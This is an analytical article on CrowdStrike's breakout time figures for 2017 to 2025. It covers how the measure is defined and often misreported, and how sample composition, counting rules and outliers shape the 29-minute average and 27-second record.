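# The 29-minute average and 27-second record in CrowdStrike's 2026 breakout time figures

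## What breakout time measures

In February 2026 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that criminal intruders in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to get from the first computer they entered in a victim's network to a second one. In 2024 the average was 48 minutes. The fastest intruder of 2025 took 27 seconds.

CrowdStrike calls this interval breakout time. The figures appear in its *2026 Global Threat Report*, which was published in 2026 and covers 2025. The figures are for eCrime, CrowdStrike's term for attackers who are after money, and the average excludes groups working for governments.

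CrowdStrike sells security software under the name Falcon. A small program, the sensor, runs on a customer's computers and sends the company a continuous record of activity on them. The software blocks malicious programs automatically. A team of human analysts called OverWatch searches the same records for intruders who have got past it, often by using real passwords and ordinary administrative tools. CrowdStrike's *Vendor Hype Gives New Meaning to the Term “Zero Trust Security”* (2021), a reply to rival vendors, says the team found more than 65,000 potential hands-on intrusions over the past year, or one every eight minutes. A second team works out which group is behind an intrusion and names the group, using names that end in SPIDER for criminals.

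CrowdStrike can time only the activity it observes. Its data come from the organisations it works with, as Loeb (2019) pointed out about the 2018 figures in *Russia – Fastest State Threat in the World*. Some machines at those organisations have no sensor. In *The Myth of Part-Time Threat Hunting*, a blog post on its 2020 data, CrowdStrike wrote that its hunters routinely saw intruders start moving towards other machines from one without a sensor. The company cannot fully observe the start of such an intrusion.

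CrowdStrike also sells fast, automated detection, and shorter breakout times strengthen the case for buying it. The 2026 report closes with eight pages listing the company's products and services. The measure has supported that case from early on. *Breakout Time* (Taschler, 2018), written by CrowdStrike's director of product marketing, presented it to readers of a trade publication as a yardstick for security spending. This commercial interest doesn't make the number wrong, and few organisations watch enough intrusions to produce one at all. But CrowdStrike chooses what to count and how to word the result, and it holds the data. On the report's web page, CrowdStrike (2026) gives its own proprietary intelligence as the source.

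### From the first foothold to the second machine

An intrusion begins with initial access, when an intruder first gains control of a system or account in the victim's network. An employee may have clicked on a malicious link, or the intruder may have exploited a flaw in a server that faces the internet. During the next stage, reconnaissance, the intruder maps the network, noting user accounts, devices and databases, and plans a route to their goal (IBM, 2024). This first access often carries only an ordinary employee's rights, so the intruder looks for more passwords or for a way to gain an administrator's powers (privilege escalation). The intruder then uses these to reach another system in the same organisation, which is called lateral movement. Data theft (exfiltration) or the encryption of files for ransom usually follows.

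CrowdStrike's timeline of a mid-2025 intrusion illustrates the pace. A group CrowdStrike calls SCATTERED SPIDER persuaded a help desk to reset an employee's password. In the first 15 minutes, it logged in and searched the victim's documents for descriptions of the network. Over the next 45 minutes, it moved to a virtual desktop system and gathered information about users and computers. It then logged in to a second account, where it found a password for the software that manages the victim's virtual machines. Within three hours, it had extracted the central database of account credentials. Only one of the machines it touched carried a sensor.

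The group did not need to write a virus for any step in that account up to the theft of the credentials. CrowdStrike calls such cases interactive intrusions, because the attacker directs the actions inside the network instead of leaving them to self-running malware. Many involve no malicious program. The company classed 82% of its detections in 2025 as malware-free, meaning they relied on valid logins and legitimate tools.

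Breakout time runs from initial access to lateral movement. CrowdStrike's *First-Ever Adversary Ranking in 2019 Global Threat Report* (2019) gives the fullest description. There, the company starts timing at an event such as a clicked link or an exploited flaw and includes the time an intruder spends on reconnaissance, privilege escalation and credential theft. In one case from the second half of 2020, a criminal group broke into a document-sharing server at an American engineering firm. CrowdStrike set the end point at the first evidence of malicious activity on a second machine, 4 minutes and 7 seconds after the server was compromised.

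When it announced the first published average, CrowdStrike (2018) defined breakout time as how long intruders take to "jump off the initial system they compromised" and move to other machines. CrowdStrike (2026) called it "the period between initial access and lateral movement onto another system" in the blog post that accompanied the 2026 report. The definitions are essentially the same, but the newer one better fits break-ins that begin with a stolen account rather than a particular computer.

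Press accounts from 2019 define breakout time more loosely. WaterISAC's *Russian Hackers Go from Foothold to Full-on Breach in 19 Minutes* (2019), a notice from a security information service for water utilities, says it ends when hackers begin "jumping to other machines or escalating their privileges". By that definition, an intruder who became administrator of the first computer would already have broken out. CrowdStrike's own texts are also somewhat ambiguous. In a press release, CrowdStrike (2019) ended breakout time when intruders "can move laterally", which could describe an ability as well as an act, and its 2021 reply to rivals mentioned privilege escalation as one of the actions that lead to lateral movement.

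### Why the second machine matters

A defender who catches an intruder on one computer can disconnect the computer, change the passwords used on it and rebuild it. In its 2021 text, CrowdStrike called this "minor cleanup work" and contrasted it with the long forensic investigation and the service disruption or data breach that may follow once the intruder has spread. By then the intruder may hold several machines and have more than one way back into each. The defenders have to find them all, because the intruder can start again from any they miss. Speed also matters because, according to CrowdStrike's *What is Lateral Movement?*, an intruder's movement can look like normal network traffic once they have administrative rights.

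Taschler wrote that the first machine an intruder enters is almost never the one they need. A receptionist's laptop may be easy to enter but hold nothing worth stealing, so the intruder has to move to other machines, which gives defenders a chance to stop them. CrowdStrike therefore treats breakout time as a deadline, and recommends that defenders detect an intrusion within one minute, investigate it within ten and contain it within sixty.

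This is a reasonable description of the costs, but CrowdStrike doesn't put amounts on them. Reaching a second machine also doesn't mean a fixed amount of damage. The machine may be an office computer with nothing on it or the server that holds every customer record, and the breakout time would be the same in either case.

### What the measure is often taken for

Breakout time is measured from the moment an attacker has broken in. The attacker may have spent weeks beforehand looking for a flaw or trying to buy a stolen password, but that time isn't included. CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike says attackers are moving through networks in under 30 minutes* correctly described it as the time from the initial intrusion to other systems in the network. The most common misreading is that breakout time measures how long it takes to break in. IBTimes UK's *Cyberattack Breakout in Just 27 Seconds?* defined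 the term correctly, but in the next paragraph described the 29 minutes as the time criminals take "to break in". *Breakout time shrinks*, an article on the news site it-daily, carried the headline "Attackers breach networks in under 30 minutes" above a correct first sentence. A year earlier, eSecurity Planet's *CrowdStrike 2025 Global Threat Report* had described the previous record as "51-Second Breaches".

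Other accounts put the end of the interval too late. WaterISAC's "full-on breach" suggests that the intruder has the whole network after 19 minutes, the approximate average for Russian state groups in the 2018 data. FedTech's *Cyberattackers Can Cause Damage in the Blink of an Eye* (2019) described the same figure as the time Russian hackers need "to get inside a network and wreak havoc", but breakout time starts once the intruder is inside and ends when they reach a second system. Gaining control of an organisation can take longer. SCATTERED SPIDER was on the virtual desktop system within the hour and needed up to two hours more to obtain the central credentials.

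FedTech also compared the 19 minutes with an average dwell time of 101 days for 2017, as though one statistic had replaced the other. Dwell time runs from initial access until the defender discovers the intruder, whereas breakout time ends with an action by the intruder, so a single intrusion can have a breakout time of minutes and a dwell time of months. Comparing the two can be useful if they are treated as separate measures. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations compared the 2018 breakout figures with a Ponemon Institute study in which companies took an average of 197 days to detect a breach and another 69 to contain it. Some intruders want to stay for a long time. CrowdStrike's 2026 report describes a Chinese group, WARP PANDA, that kept its access to one victim for 22 months, probably to collect intelligence.

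Data theft can start before breakout, so breakout time does not measure how quickly theft begins. Euronews (2019) mistakenly described breakout time as the speed at which hackers "break into a network and start stealing data". In 2025, a criminal group that CrowdStrike calls CHATTY SPIDER talked an employee of an American law firm into giving it remote control of a workstation. After 2 minutes and 44 seconds, the group tried to send files out with a transfer program, but a firewall blocked the connection. At 4 minutes and 3 seconds, it began moving files to Google Drive instead. OverWatch detected the activity before the group had finished.

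CHATTY SPIDER takes data only from the first machine and from the shared folders that machine can open. It does not need to move to a second computer, so an intrusion of this kind has no breakout time. However, CrowdStrike (2026) listed the four-minute theft in its February press release under the heading "Fastest Breakout Time on Record", directly after the 29-minute and 27-second figures. A reader could easily take all three for breakout times.

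### Which intrusions enter the average

The calculation excludes both intrusions like the law-firm case and those that somebody stops on the first machine. CrowdStrike was explicit about this in its earlier publications. It computed the 2018 averages from intrusions in which it had detected lateral movement and could name the group or country behind it, and the 2020 criminal average from hands-on intrusions "where breakout time was able to be derived". The average therefore covers only intruders who broke out and doesn't show how many tried.

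A falling average breakout time can reflect quicker attackers, quicker defenders or both, because the average includes only intruders who break out. Suppose four intruders would need 10, 20, 60 and 150 minutes to reach a second machine. If nobody interferes, their average is 60 minutes. If defenders improve and stop every intruder who is still on the first machine after 45 minutes, only the two quickest break out and the average falls to 15 minutes, although no intruder has become faster. The 2026 report does not give the number of intrusions that ended before a breakout, so readers cannot separate the two effects.

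CrowdStrike acknowledged in 2019 that breakout time also depends on the victim's defences, and that a group that picks badly protected networks will move through them faster. The company expected such differences to shrink over time because the groups it tracks attack many industries and regions.

### Mean, median and record

CrowdStrike publishes an average breakout time for each year. "Average" usually refers to the mean, which is the sum of all the times divided by the number of intrusions. The median is the middle time when they are sorted from shortest to longest. For breakout times, the two can differ widely. For example, if five intrusions had breakout times of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 95 minutes, the mean would be 29 minutes and the median 15, and four of the five intruders would be faster than the mean.

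Real breakout times appear to have this lopsided shape, since none can be shorter than zero and some last many hours. In CrowdStrike's 2020 data, the mean for criminal intrusions was more than an hour, yet in 44% of them the intruder reached another machine in under 30 minutes. A security team that assumed it had the mean time to respond would have been too late in a large share of cases. The 2026 report gives neither a median nor the share of intrusions below a given time, so it is unclear how typical a 29-minute breakout was in 2025.

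The 27-second record is the breakout time of the single fastest intrusion in the data. Adam Meyers, who heads the CrowdStrike division behind the report, told CyberScoop that the record a year earlier was 51 seconds. Such a record can only hold or fall, and it tends to fall as a company observes more intrusions, even if attackers in general behave as they did before. It also has almost no effect on the mean. If a 27-second intrusion is added to a hundred that average 29 minutes, the mean drops by about 17 seconds. Adding a ten-hour intrusion instead would raise it by more than five and a half minutes. The yearly average is therefore far more sensitive to the slowest intrusions than to the fastest, and it can fall sharply in a year with fewer very slow cases even if the fastest intrusions are no faster.

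## 2018 to 2020: the measure is introduced and the average rises

CrowdStrike published its first average breakout time on 26 February 2018. In 2017, intruders took an average of 1 hour and 58 minutes to move from the first machine they compromised to another. CrowdStrike (2018) based this figure on incidents it had observed and included all attackers, both criminals and government groups. The 29-minute average for 2025 covers only eCrime, so the two figures do not belong to the same series, although CrowdStrike calls both average breakout time.

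Over the next two years the average rose to 4 hours and 37 minutes for 2018 and about 9 hours for 2019, more than four times its starting level. CrowdStrike did not believe that intruders had slowed down that much, and it continued to urge its customers to act quickly.

### The 1-10-60 rule

Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike and its chief technology officer at the time, used the first average to support the company's targets of one minute to detect an intrusion, ten to investigate it and sixty to contain it. He called these targets the 1-10-60 rule. In *Testimony on the Department of Defense’s Cybersecurity Acquisition and Practices*, Alperovitch (2018) urged a US Senate subcommittee to have the Department of Defense adopt the rule.

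Alperovitch assumes that somebody will always get in. Some employees will click on a bad link whatever training they receive, and a foreign intelligence service may recruit an insider. So he argues that defenders should ask how long an intruder needs to get from the first machine to something sensitive. CrowdStrike had studied about 25,000 attempted breaches from 2017, and he called the resulting figure of 1 hour and 58 minutes "the time to beat". Taschler supported the same assumption by noting that defences that block 99.9% of attempts still let through one in a thousand.

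In Information Age's interview *Crowdstrike CTO on securing the endpoint and responding to a breach*, Alperovitch explained what each target involves. Detection within a minute has to be mostly automatic. Investigators then have to determine whether the alert is a real intrusion and how far it reaches. Ejecting the intruder takes longest, partly because the security team may have to consult whoever in the business is responsible for the machine. An intruder ejected within the hour, he reasoned, would probably not have had time to reach anything critical. Even a team that took the steps in sequence and used all the time allowed would finish in 71 minutes, 47 minutes less than the average breakout time in 2017.

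That margin doesn't show how many of the 2017 breakouts a team that met the targets would have prevented, because CrowdStrike did not say what share of them came within the first hour.

The rule makes more sense as a goal for well-run security teams, with breakout time as an argument for adopting it, than as something derived from the average. Alperovitch told the senators that the best private companies were already trying to meet its three time targets and that some routinely did. An average of 1 hour and 58 minutes does not imply one minute for detection or ten for investigation. CrowdStrike also kept the rule when the average more than doubled the following year, and its *2020 Global Threat Report* (2020) repeated it beside an average of nine hours.

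Alperovitch also wanted company boards to track the three times every month or quarter and hold their security executives to them. Most organisations were far from the targets. In November 2019 CrowdStrike (2019) published a survey of 1,900 senior IT and security staff, which it had commissioned from the research firm Vanson Bourne. Respondents reported that their organisations took an average of 162 hours, or nearly seven days, to detect and respond to a breach. Survey answers are a weak substitute for measured times, and CrowdStrike sells faster detection. But the gap between a week and an hour is too wide for ordinary errors of recall to explain.

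### The ranking of February 2019

In its 2019 report, CrowdStrike grouped the intruders of 2018 by origin and ranked them by speed. Its press release gave the averages to the second (CrowdStrike, 2019), and TechTarget's *CrowdStrike report says breakout time for threat actors is increasing* added the average for all intrusions.

| Attackers | Ending of CrowdStrike's names | Average breakout time, 2018 |
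|---|---|---|
| Russian state groups | BEAR | 18 min 49 s |
| North Korean state groups | CHOLLIMA | 2 h 20 min 14 s |
| Chinese state groups | PANDA | 4 h 0 min 26 s |
| Iranian state groups | KITTEN | 5 h 9 min 4 s |
| eCrime | SPIDER | 9 h 42 min 23 s |
| All intrusions | | 4 h 37 min |

The Russian groups were more than seven times as fast as the North Koreans and about 31 times as fast as the criminals. Alperovitch wrote in CrowdStrike's announcement of the ranking that the company had expected Russia to come first, but not by so much. North Korea's second place also surprised him, and he attributed that ranking partly to the country's almost 20 years of aggressive hacking operations.

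CrowdStrike said it based the ranking on more than 30,000 breach attempts it stopped in 2018. The averages may be based on far fewer attempts, because they cover only identified attackers who broke out. Neither the press release nor Alperovitch's post gives that number.

The Russian average may be based on especially few cases. Loeb called the Russian groups the most prolific of the year, but Coda Story's *Russian Hacker Groups Can Infiltrate a Computer System In 19 Minutes* reported from the same CrowdStrike data that China, Iran and North Korea each carried out more attacks than Russia. If CrowdStrike had timed 20 Russian intrusions, for example, one more that took ten hours would have raised the average from 19 minutes to about 47. Russia would still have ranked first, but by a much smaller margin. The data may not have been precise enough to justify giving the average to the second.

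The ranking also omits the United States, Britain and their closest intelligence partners, because CrowdStrike's data did not include their targets. Alperovitch expected that these countries would have ranked at the top.

### Does speed mean skill?

Alperovitch offered the ranking as a measure of skill. He argued that breakout time depends on how well a group's people work once they are inside a network. Security firms could instead rank groups by their malicious software or by how many zero-day exploits they use (attacks on flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about), but he said a group with enough money can buy those. He added that individual groups within a category could differ widely. Loeb noted that some Chinese groups were considerably faster than the Chinese average, and quoted CrowdStrike's admission that researchers with other data might arrive at different times.

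In Nextgov's *You Have 19 Minutes to React If the Russians Hack Your Network* (2019), Peter Singer, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, said skill was probably only one of several reasons some countries' hackers moved faster than others. He also pointed to how each country weighed the chance and consequences of getting caught, and to whether a group was exploring whatever targets turned up or looking for something specific in a chosen one. He was still impressed by the Russian average.

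In the same article, Mike Carpenter, a former Pentagon official responsible for Russia policy, said the Russians were the most risk-tolerant attackers because they had faced so few repercussions. If he was right, they may have been fast partly because they didn't mind being noticed.

Ben Read, an analyst at CrowdStrike's competitor FireEye, gave a reason why a capable group might look slow. The group may send phishing emails to thousands of people but care about only a handful of them. It will act at once when one of the handful clicks, and leave anyone else who clicks for a few hours. Those hours count towards breakout time even though nobody is working on the intrusion.

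In *Crowdstrike*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Knake accepted that speed meant skill and called China's four-hour breakout time embarrassingly slow. He joked that defenders could work out their response to a Chinese intrusion over a leisurely lunch. He attributed the slowness to China having too many groups running too many operations to keep up professional standards. CrowdStrike alone tracked more than 25 of these groups.

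The four-hour average fits Knake's and Read's explanations equally well, so it can't support that conclusion. A group that means to collect intelligence for months gains little from reaching a second machine in 20 minutes, and moving that fast may expose it.

Knake's argument about defence was stronger. If Russian groups break out in 19 minutes, a team that takes an hour to contain them is too late, and he suggested that software should quarantine a compromised machine without waiting for a person. Alperovitch had himself conceded that organisations expecting Russian intruders might have to be faster than the 1-10-60 rule required.

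### Why the average rose

The average breakout time rose from 1 hour and 58 minutes in 2017 to 4 hours and 37 minutes in 2018. CrowdStrike said this was because more of the intrusions came from slower attackers and more organisations had installed modern security software. Jennifer Ayers, who ran the OverWatch team, told TechTarget that the increase was "a good thing". She suggested that handovers also contributed, since some attackers divide the work between groups and time may pass before the next group takes over.

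Better software is the hardest explanation to reconcile with how CrowdStrike calculates the average. The average excludes intruders stopped on the first machine, so catching slow intruders there shortens it. Better software would lengthen the average only if it delayed intruders who eventually got past the first machine, or if it stopped mainly fast ones. Either is possible, but CrowdStrike published nothing that would let readers check.

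CrowdStrike (2020) released its next report on 3 March 2020, with an average of 9 hours for 2019. This time the company attributed the increase to a dramatic rise in the eCrime attacks it observed, because criminals tended to take much longer to break out than state groups. State groups' times had not changed much.

An average can rise like this even if no attacker slows down. Suppose state attackers always take 20 minutes to break out and criminals always take 600. In the first year, state attackers carry out 60% of the intrusions and criminals 40%, so the average is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 600, or 252 minutes. In the second year, the state attackers' share falls to 20% and the criminals' rises to 80%, so the average is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 600, or 484 minutes. The average has nearly doubled, though every attacker works at the same speed as before. Statisticians call this a composition effect. Neither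 average matches the time of any intrusion in the example, and a defender who assumed 252 minutes were available would be nearly four hours too late to stop a state attacker from breaking out.

The actual mix of state-sponsored and criminal campaigns shifted about as sharply. MeriTalk (2019) reported that, among the campaigns CrowdStrike could classify, state-sponsored groups accounted for 75% in the first half of 2018 and criminals for 25%. A year later the shares were 39% and 61%. CrowdStrike's *OverWatch 2019 Mid-Year Report* (2019) also put the criminal share at 61% and reported that it had more than doubled.

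When CrowdStrike (2019) released those figures in October, it said that criminals were changing their methods and that state groups had not become less active. Instead of attacking large numbers of targets, more criminals were choosing particular organisations and working through their networks by hand, as state groups do, to get bigger payments. Much of this was what CrowdStrike calls big game hunting, the use of ransomware against large organisations that can afford a large ransom. Criminals could also hire such methods from one another.

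These numbers allow a rough test of CrowdStrike's explanation. If criminals made up 25% of the intrusions in the 2018 average and took 9 hours and 42 minutes on average, the state groups must have averaged about 2 hours and 55 minutes for the overall figure to be 4 hours and 37 minutes. That is plausible, since it lies between the Russian and Iranian averages. If the criminal share then rises to 61% and both groups' averages stay the same, the overall average becomes about 7 hours and 4 minutes.

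On this estimate, the change in mix accounts for slightly more than half of the rise to 9 hours. It would account for all of the rise only if criminals made up about 90% of the intrusions in the average. Otherwise, criminals were slower in 2019 than in 2018, possibly because many were new to working by hand. The estimate is approximate because it uses shares of campaigns in half a year, not shares of the intrusions that CrowdStrike timed. The 2020 report's page on breakout time does not include a separate average for criminals, which would have settled the question.

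An average over all attackers therefore depends mostly on who is attacking CrowdStrike's customers, and the company was growing fast. The number of events it recorded each week rose from about one trillion at the time of the 2019 report to more than three trillion one year later. If the newer customers were the kind of organisation that criminals prefer, their arrival alone would have lengthened the average.

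The average fell to 4 hours and 28 minutes in 2020, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Concern as Attacker “Breakout” Time Halves in 2020* (2021), although criminals were by then behind 79% of the hands-on attacks CrowdStrike saw. At 2018 speeds, that mix of attackers would have averaged more than eight hours, so the criminal breakouts in the data must have become much quicker. CrowdStrike's later headline averages cover only eCrime, so changes in the balance between criminals and states no longer affect them.

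## 2021 to 2025: the criminal average falls from 98 to 48 minutes

CrowdStrike first published a headline average for criminals alone in September 2021. Its *2021 Threat Hunting Report* (2021), which is separate from the annual Global Threat Report, put average eCrime breakout time at 92 minutes for the twelve months to June 2021. The *2022 Global Threat Report* (2022) made the same change, giving an average of 98 minutes for eCrime intrusions in 2021.

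CrowdStrike did not explain the new scope where it introduced these figures. One likely reason is that criminals had come to account for most of the intrusions its analysts saw. In CrowdStrike's *2021 Global Threat Report* (2021), they were responsible for 79% of attributed intrusions in 2020, up from 69% in 2019. An average for criminals is also more useful to an ordinary company, which is more likely to be attacked by an extortion gang than by a foreign intelligence service. It also avoids the distortion that changes in the mix of attackers had caused in the average for all attackers.

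The new average depends on knowing who the intruder was. CrowdStrike could not attribute 32% of the hands-on intrusions it saw in 2021. *Nowhere to Hide* (2022), CrowdStrike's Threat Hunting Report, explained that the company's analysts often catch intruders before they have left enough traces to identify them. Most of those unidentified intruders probably never reached a second machine, so they would not have entered the average anyway.

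Infosecurity Magazine did not specify whether the 2020 average of 4 hours and 28 minutes covered all attackers or only criminals, but the difference is probably small. If it covered all attackers, criminals made up 79% of the intrusions, and state groups still averaged the 2 hours and 55 minutes estimated above for 2018, then criminals would have averaged about 4 hours and 53 minutes. Either way, the criminal average fell by roughly two thirds between 2020 and 2021, a far steeper drop than in any of the next three years.

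### Annual averages and records

CrowdStrike's *2023 Global Threat Report Executive Summary* (2023) gave an average of 84 minutes for 2022. CrowdStrike (2024) announced an average of 62 minutes for 2023 and a fastest time of 2 minutes and 7 seconds. The average for 2024 was 48 minutes, and the record was 51 seconds.

| Data year | Average eCrime breakout time | Fastest case | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
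| 2021 | 98 min | – | CrowdStrike, 2022 report |
| 2022 | 84 min | – | CrowdStrike, 2023 summary |
| 2023 | 62 min | 2 min 7 s | CrowdStrike, 2024 press release |
| 2024 | 48 min | 51 s | eSecurity Planet |

The average halved in three years, falling by 14% in 2022, 26% in 2023 and 23% in 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attacker Breakout Time Falls to Just One Hour* (2024) reported the 2023 fall, from 84 minutes to 62, as a 35% drop in time, but 35% is the increase in speed (84 divided by 62 is about 1.35).

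CrowdStrike did not give a fastest breakout time alongside its averages for 2021 and 2022. CRN's *5 Big Things To Know From CrowdStrike's 2024 Threat Report* (2024) gave the 2022 record as seven minutes, but it also gave that year's average as 79 minutes, while CrowdStrike's annual figure is 84. Both of CRN's numbers may come from a Threat Hunting Report, which covers a different period.

The announcement for 2023 also described an intruder who installed the first tools for exploring the network 31 seconds after gaining access. At that pace, a person has almost no time to read an alert before the intruder starts looking for the next machine. This was one case, and the average breakout time that year was 62 minutes.

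### The Threat Hunting Report figures

The Threat Hunting Reports of 2021 and 2022 each cover July to June. They give these averages for eCrime:

- July 2020 to June 2021: 92 minutes, with 36% of intruders reaching another machine in under 30 minutes.
- July 2021 to June 2022: 84 minutes, with 30% in under 30 minutes.

Plotting these figures on the same line as the annual ones would count the same intrusions twice, because each period shares six months with one calendar year and six with the next. The line would also show criminals slowing from 92 minutes to 98 in 2021, although the two averages share half a year of intrusions and CrowdStrike called 98 minutes "essentially unchanged" from the summer figure.

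Several accounts mixed the two series anyway. TechTarget treated the 92 minutes as the 2020 average and reported a slight rise in 2021. SearchSecurity's *CrowdStrike threat report* (2021) compared the 92 minutes with 4 hours and 37 minutes "in 2020", which is actually the 2018 figure for all attackers, to get a 67% decrease. Similarly, when CrowdStrike announced the 2022 summer figure, it said breakout time had fallen to 84 minutes from the 98 in its annual report, although both periods include the second half of 2021.

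The press release for the 2021 summer report, CrowdStrike's *Adversaries are Accelerating Targeted Access to Critical Networks 3x Times Faster* (2021), called the 92 minutes "a threefold decrease from 2020" without saying that the figure covered only criminals. The two periods overlap in the second half of 2020. If criminals averaged 92 minutes in that half, and CrowdStrike timed equal numbers of intrusions in each half of the year, they must have averaged about 7 hours and 24 minutes in the first half to bring the year's average to 4 hours and 28 minutes. That is possible, since criminals had averaged more than nine hours in 2018, but it would mean that the average fell by almost six hours within a few months. A change in what CrowdStrike counted could also explain the drop.

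The summer report gives an average of 84 minutes and a malware-free share of 71% for the year to June 2022, and CrowdStrike's annual report gives the same two figures for calendar 2022. The match could be a coincidence, or CrowdStrike may have reused the summer numbers, in which case the 2022 row of the table covers July 2021 to June 2022.

### Fewer slow intrusions

The share of breakouts under 30 minutes is more informative than the average. That share fell from 44% in CrowdStrike's data for calendar 2020 to 36% and then 30% in the two summer reports. Over the same period the average fell from hours to 84 minutes, including an eight-minute drop between the two summer reports.

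The average must therefore have fallen because the slower intrusions took less time. If the intrusions that took under half an hour averaged 15 minutes in both summer reports, the rest would have averaged about 2 hours and 15 minutes in the first report and 1 hour and 54 minutes in the second.

CrowdStrike presented the 30% as further evidence of how fast criminals were, without mentioning that it had been 36% a year earlier. The lower share was mildly good news for security teams, because a slightly larger proportion of the intruders who broke out had left them at least half an hour to react. It is unclear whether that continued after mid-2022, because the later headline figures did not include such a share.

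### From 582 minutes to 98

CrowdStrike's February 2019 ranking put criminals' average breakout time in 2018 at 9 hours and 42 minutes (582 minutes). The 2021 average of 98 minutes is 83% lower. Both figures cover eCrime, so the change of scope cannot explain the difference, but differences in method or sample could still have contributed.

CrowdStrike used different rules for 2018 and 2021 to decide which intrusions to count. For 2021 it counted hands-on eCrime intrusions "where such a metric could be derived", which excludes infections that spread by themselves. The 2018 rule doesn't clearly exclude them. CrowdStrike has not published how many cases either rule removed.

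The starting point of the measurement may also have shifted. Criminals increasingly bought access from brokers, who break into organisations and sell the access. If a broker breaks in on Monday and the buyer logs in on Thursday, the breakout time is several days when counted from the break-in and perhaps an hour when counted from the buyer's first login. In 2019 the head of OverWatch gave such handovers as a reason for long breakout times. CrowdStrike's definition implies counting from the break-in, which its analysts may not always see.

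A few very slow cases could also account for most of the 2018 average. If nine intrusions in ten averaged 98 minutes and the tenth took about three and a half days, the overall average would be 582 minutes. Removing the slowest tenth from the data would bring the average down to 98, even if no criminals had become faster. Those cases would disappear if defenders ejected the slow intruders before they moved, or if a stricter rule about which cases to count excluded them. When it published the 2018 ranking, CrowdStrike noted that some criminals already rivalled the fastest state groups, which fits an average raised by slow cases.

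Different counting probably does not explain the whole fall. The average kept falling after 2021, while CrowdStrike's description of the measure stayed much the same, and the extortion business changed in ways that should have made intruders faster. But the published data do not show how much of the 484-minute fall between 2018 and 2021 came from faster criminals and how much from different counting. Criminals almost certainly became faster over that period, but the figures do not support the claim that they became "six times as fast".

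### What CrowdStrike said made criminals faster

CrowdStrike's staff and publications named several causes for the fall over these years, and they did not always agree. Some of the time that intruders saved came before breakout time starts.

Tom Etheridge, CrowdStrike's senior vice president of services, blamed the 2020 drop in the average on a plentiful supply of malicious software for each stage of an attack. He told Infosecurity Magazine that outdated antivirus products and overworked security staff had also made it easier for intruders to move. Two years earlier, the company had credited better security software with lengthening the average.

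Param Singh, who ran OverWatch in 2021, gave two reasons for that summer's figure. Criminals had moved from individuals to large organisations, and they could get ready-made tools through ransomware as a service, in which developers supply the encryption software and other criminals carry out the attacks. He told SearchSecurity that attackers no longer had to spend time and money building tools. Most of that saving comes before the intrusion starts, so the tools shorten breakout time only if they also help an intruder explore a network or reach the next machine. Larger targets may not make attackers faster either. A bigger network takes longer to understand, although the prospect of a large ransom attracts more capable people.

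The passage on breakout time in the 2022 annual report cited the speed as a sign of criminals' "high degree of sophistication" but did not explain the change. The surrounding pages and later publications give more detail on how criminals got into networks and moved through them.

**Bought access.** An attacker who buys access from a broker does not have to choose a victim or break in, as CrowdStrike pointed out in its report on 2020, but that work comes before breakout time starts. Some brokers, though, first obtain an administrator's powers over the whole network and advertise the result as "full access". Their customers can skip the search for better passwords, which is often the longest part of a breakout. CrowdStrike counted more than 2,500 brokers' advertisements in 2022, and its *2024 Global Threat Report* recorded a 20% increase in 2023. The most active named criminal group in the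 year to June 2022, PROPHET SPIDER, was probably a broker.

**Stolen logins.** A valid password often works on several machines, so an intruder may be able to log in to the next computer as an employee would. In 2021 a ransomware group that CrowdStrike calls WIZARD SPIDER began an intrusion at an engineering company by using a valid account to enter a domain controller, a server that checks logins for the whole network. Most intruders spend the breakout period trying to reach this kind of server. Minutes later, the group used the same account to enter a second domain controller.

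In its announcement of the 2022 figures, CrowdStrike reported an increase in calls that talked victims into downloading malicious software. SIM swapping also increased. In this scheme, a criminal has a victim's phone number transferred to another SIM card and so receives the codes that protect the victim's accounts. A successful call can replace days of sending emails and waiting for a click, but how much time it saves inside the network depends on whom the caller deceives. An IT administrator's account gives access to far more machines than a receptionist's.

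Companies use remote-management tools to repair employees' computers from a distance. An intruder who persuades someone to install one gets access to the screen, keyboard and files at once, and the traffic looks like ordinary technical support. If the victim's IT department already uses such a tool across the network, an intruder who takes control of it can access many machines in one step. CHATTY SPIDER used these tools against law firms in 2025, though its intrusions had no breakout time.

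Singh's reasons in 2021 did not include AI. In the foreword to the following annual report, CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, mentioned machine learning only as a defence that was not enough by itself. By the time it reported the 62-minute figure, CrowdStrike was warning that generative AI would help attackers launch more sophisticated attacks and let less skilled people take part. But it listed this as a threat for 2024, after the average had already fallen to 62 minutes.

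### Less malware

CrowdStrike has often presented the decline of malware alongside the fall in breakout time. In its 2026 report, the malware-free share of detections rises from 51% in 2020 to 62% in 2021, 71% in 2022, 75% in 2023 and 79% in 2024.

Intruders can save time by not using malware. They don't have to deliver a program to each new machine and get it running, because the administrative tools built into Windows are already present and trusted there. Antivirus software also has no malicious file to block, so intruders face fewer interruptions.

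The yearly shares are not all measured the same way. The 62% for 2021 covers only the last quarter of that year. CrowdStrike's summer report gave 68% for three months around the middle of 2021, so the share seems to have fallen during a year for which the series shows an 11-point rise. For 2023, the company's summary graphic described the 75% as a share of "attacks to gain initial access", a narrower category than all detections.

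The share also measures detections rather than intrusions. One intruder may set off dozens of detections, and many detections come from attacks that the software blocked immediately, so the share doesn't show what proportion of the timed breakouts involved no malware. WIZARD SPIDER used both a valid account and its own malware in its intrusion at the engineering company, and Etheridge had attributed the speed of attacks in 2020 partly to how easy malware was to get.

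The malware-free share and the average breakout time also don't move closely together. From 2021 to 2022, the share rose by nine points and the average fell by 14 minutes. Over the next two years, the share rose by only eight points, while the average fell by 36 minutes. Valid logins and built-in tools probably made intruders faster, but the malware-free share is a poor measure of how much faster.

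## The 2026 report's 29 minutes and 27 seconds

The average eCrime breakout time fell by 40% in 2025, from 48 minutes to 29. This was the largest percentage drop in the series, which starts with 2021, though the 2023 drop was larger in minutes (22, compared with 19 in 2025).

CrowdStrike devotes half a page of its 58-page report to breakout time. A bar chart shows the five annual averages, from 98 minutes in 2021 to 29 in 2025, with fewer than 80 words of accompanying text. CrowdStrike describes this change as "roughly a 70% reduction" and concludes that attackers are getting much faster at spreading from their first foothold. The 27-second record appears elsewhere, in the chief executive's foreword and on a page of headline statistics, both times without explanation.

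### The 65% and the 70%

CrowdStrike describes the fall from 48 minutes to 29 as "a 65% increase in speed". The speed did rise by about 65%, since 48/29 is about 1.65, but the time fell by 40% (19/48). If the time had fallen by 65%, the 2025 average would have been about 17 minutes.

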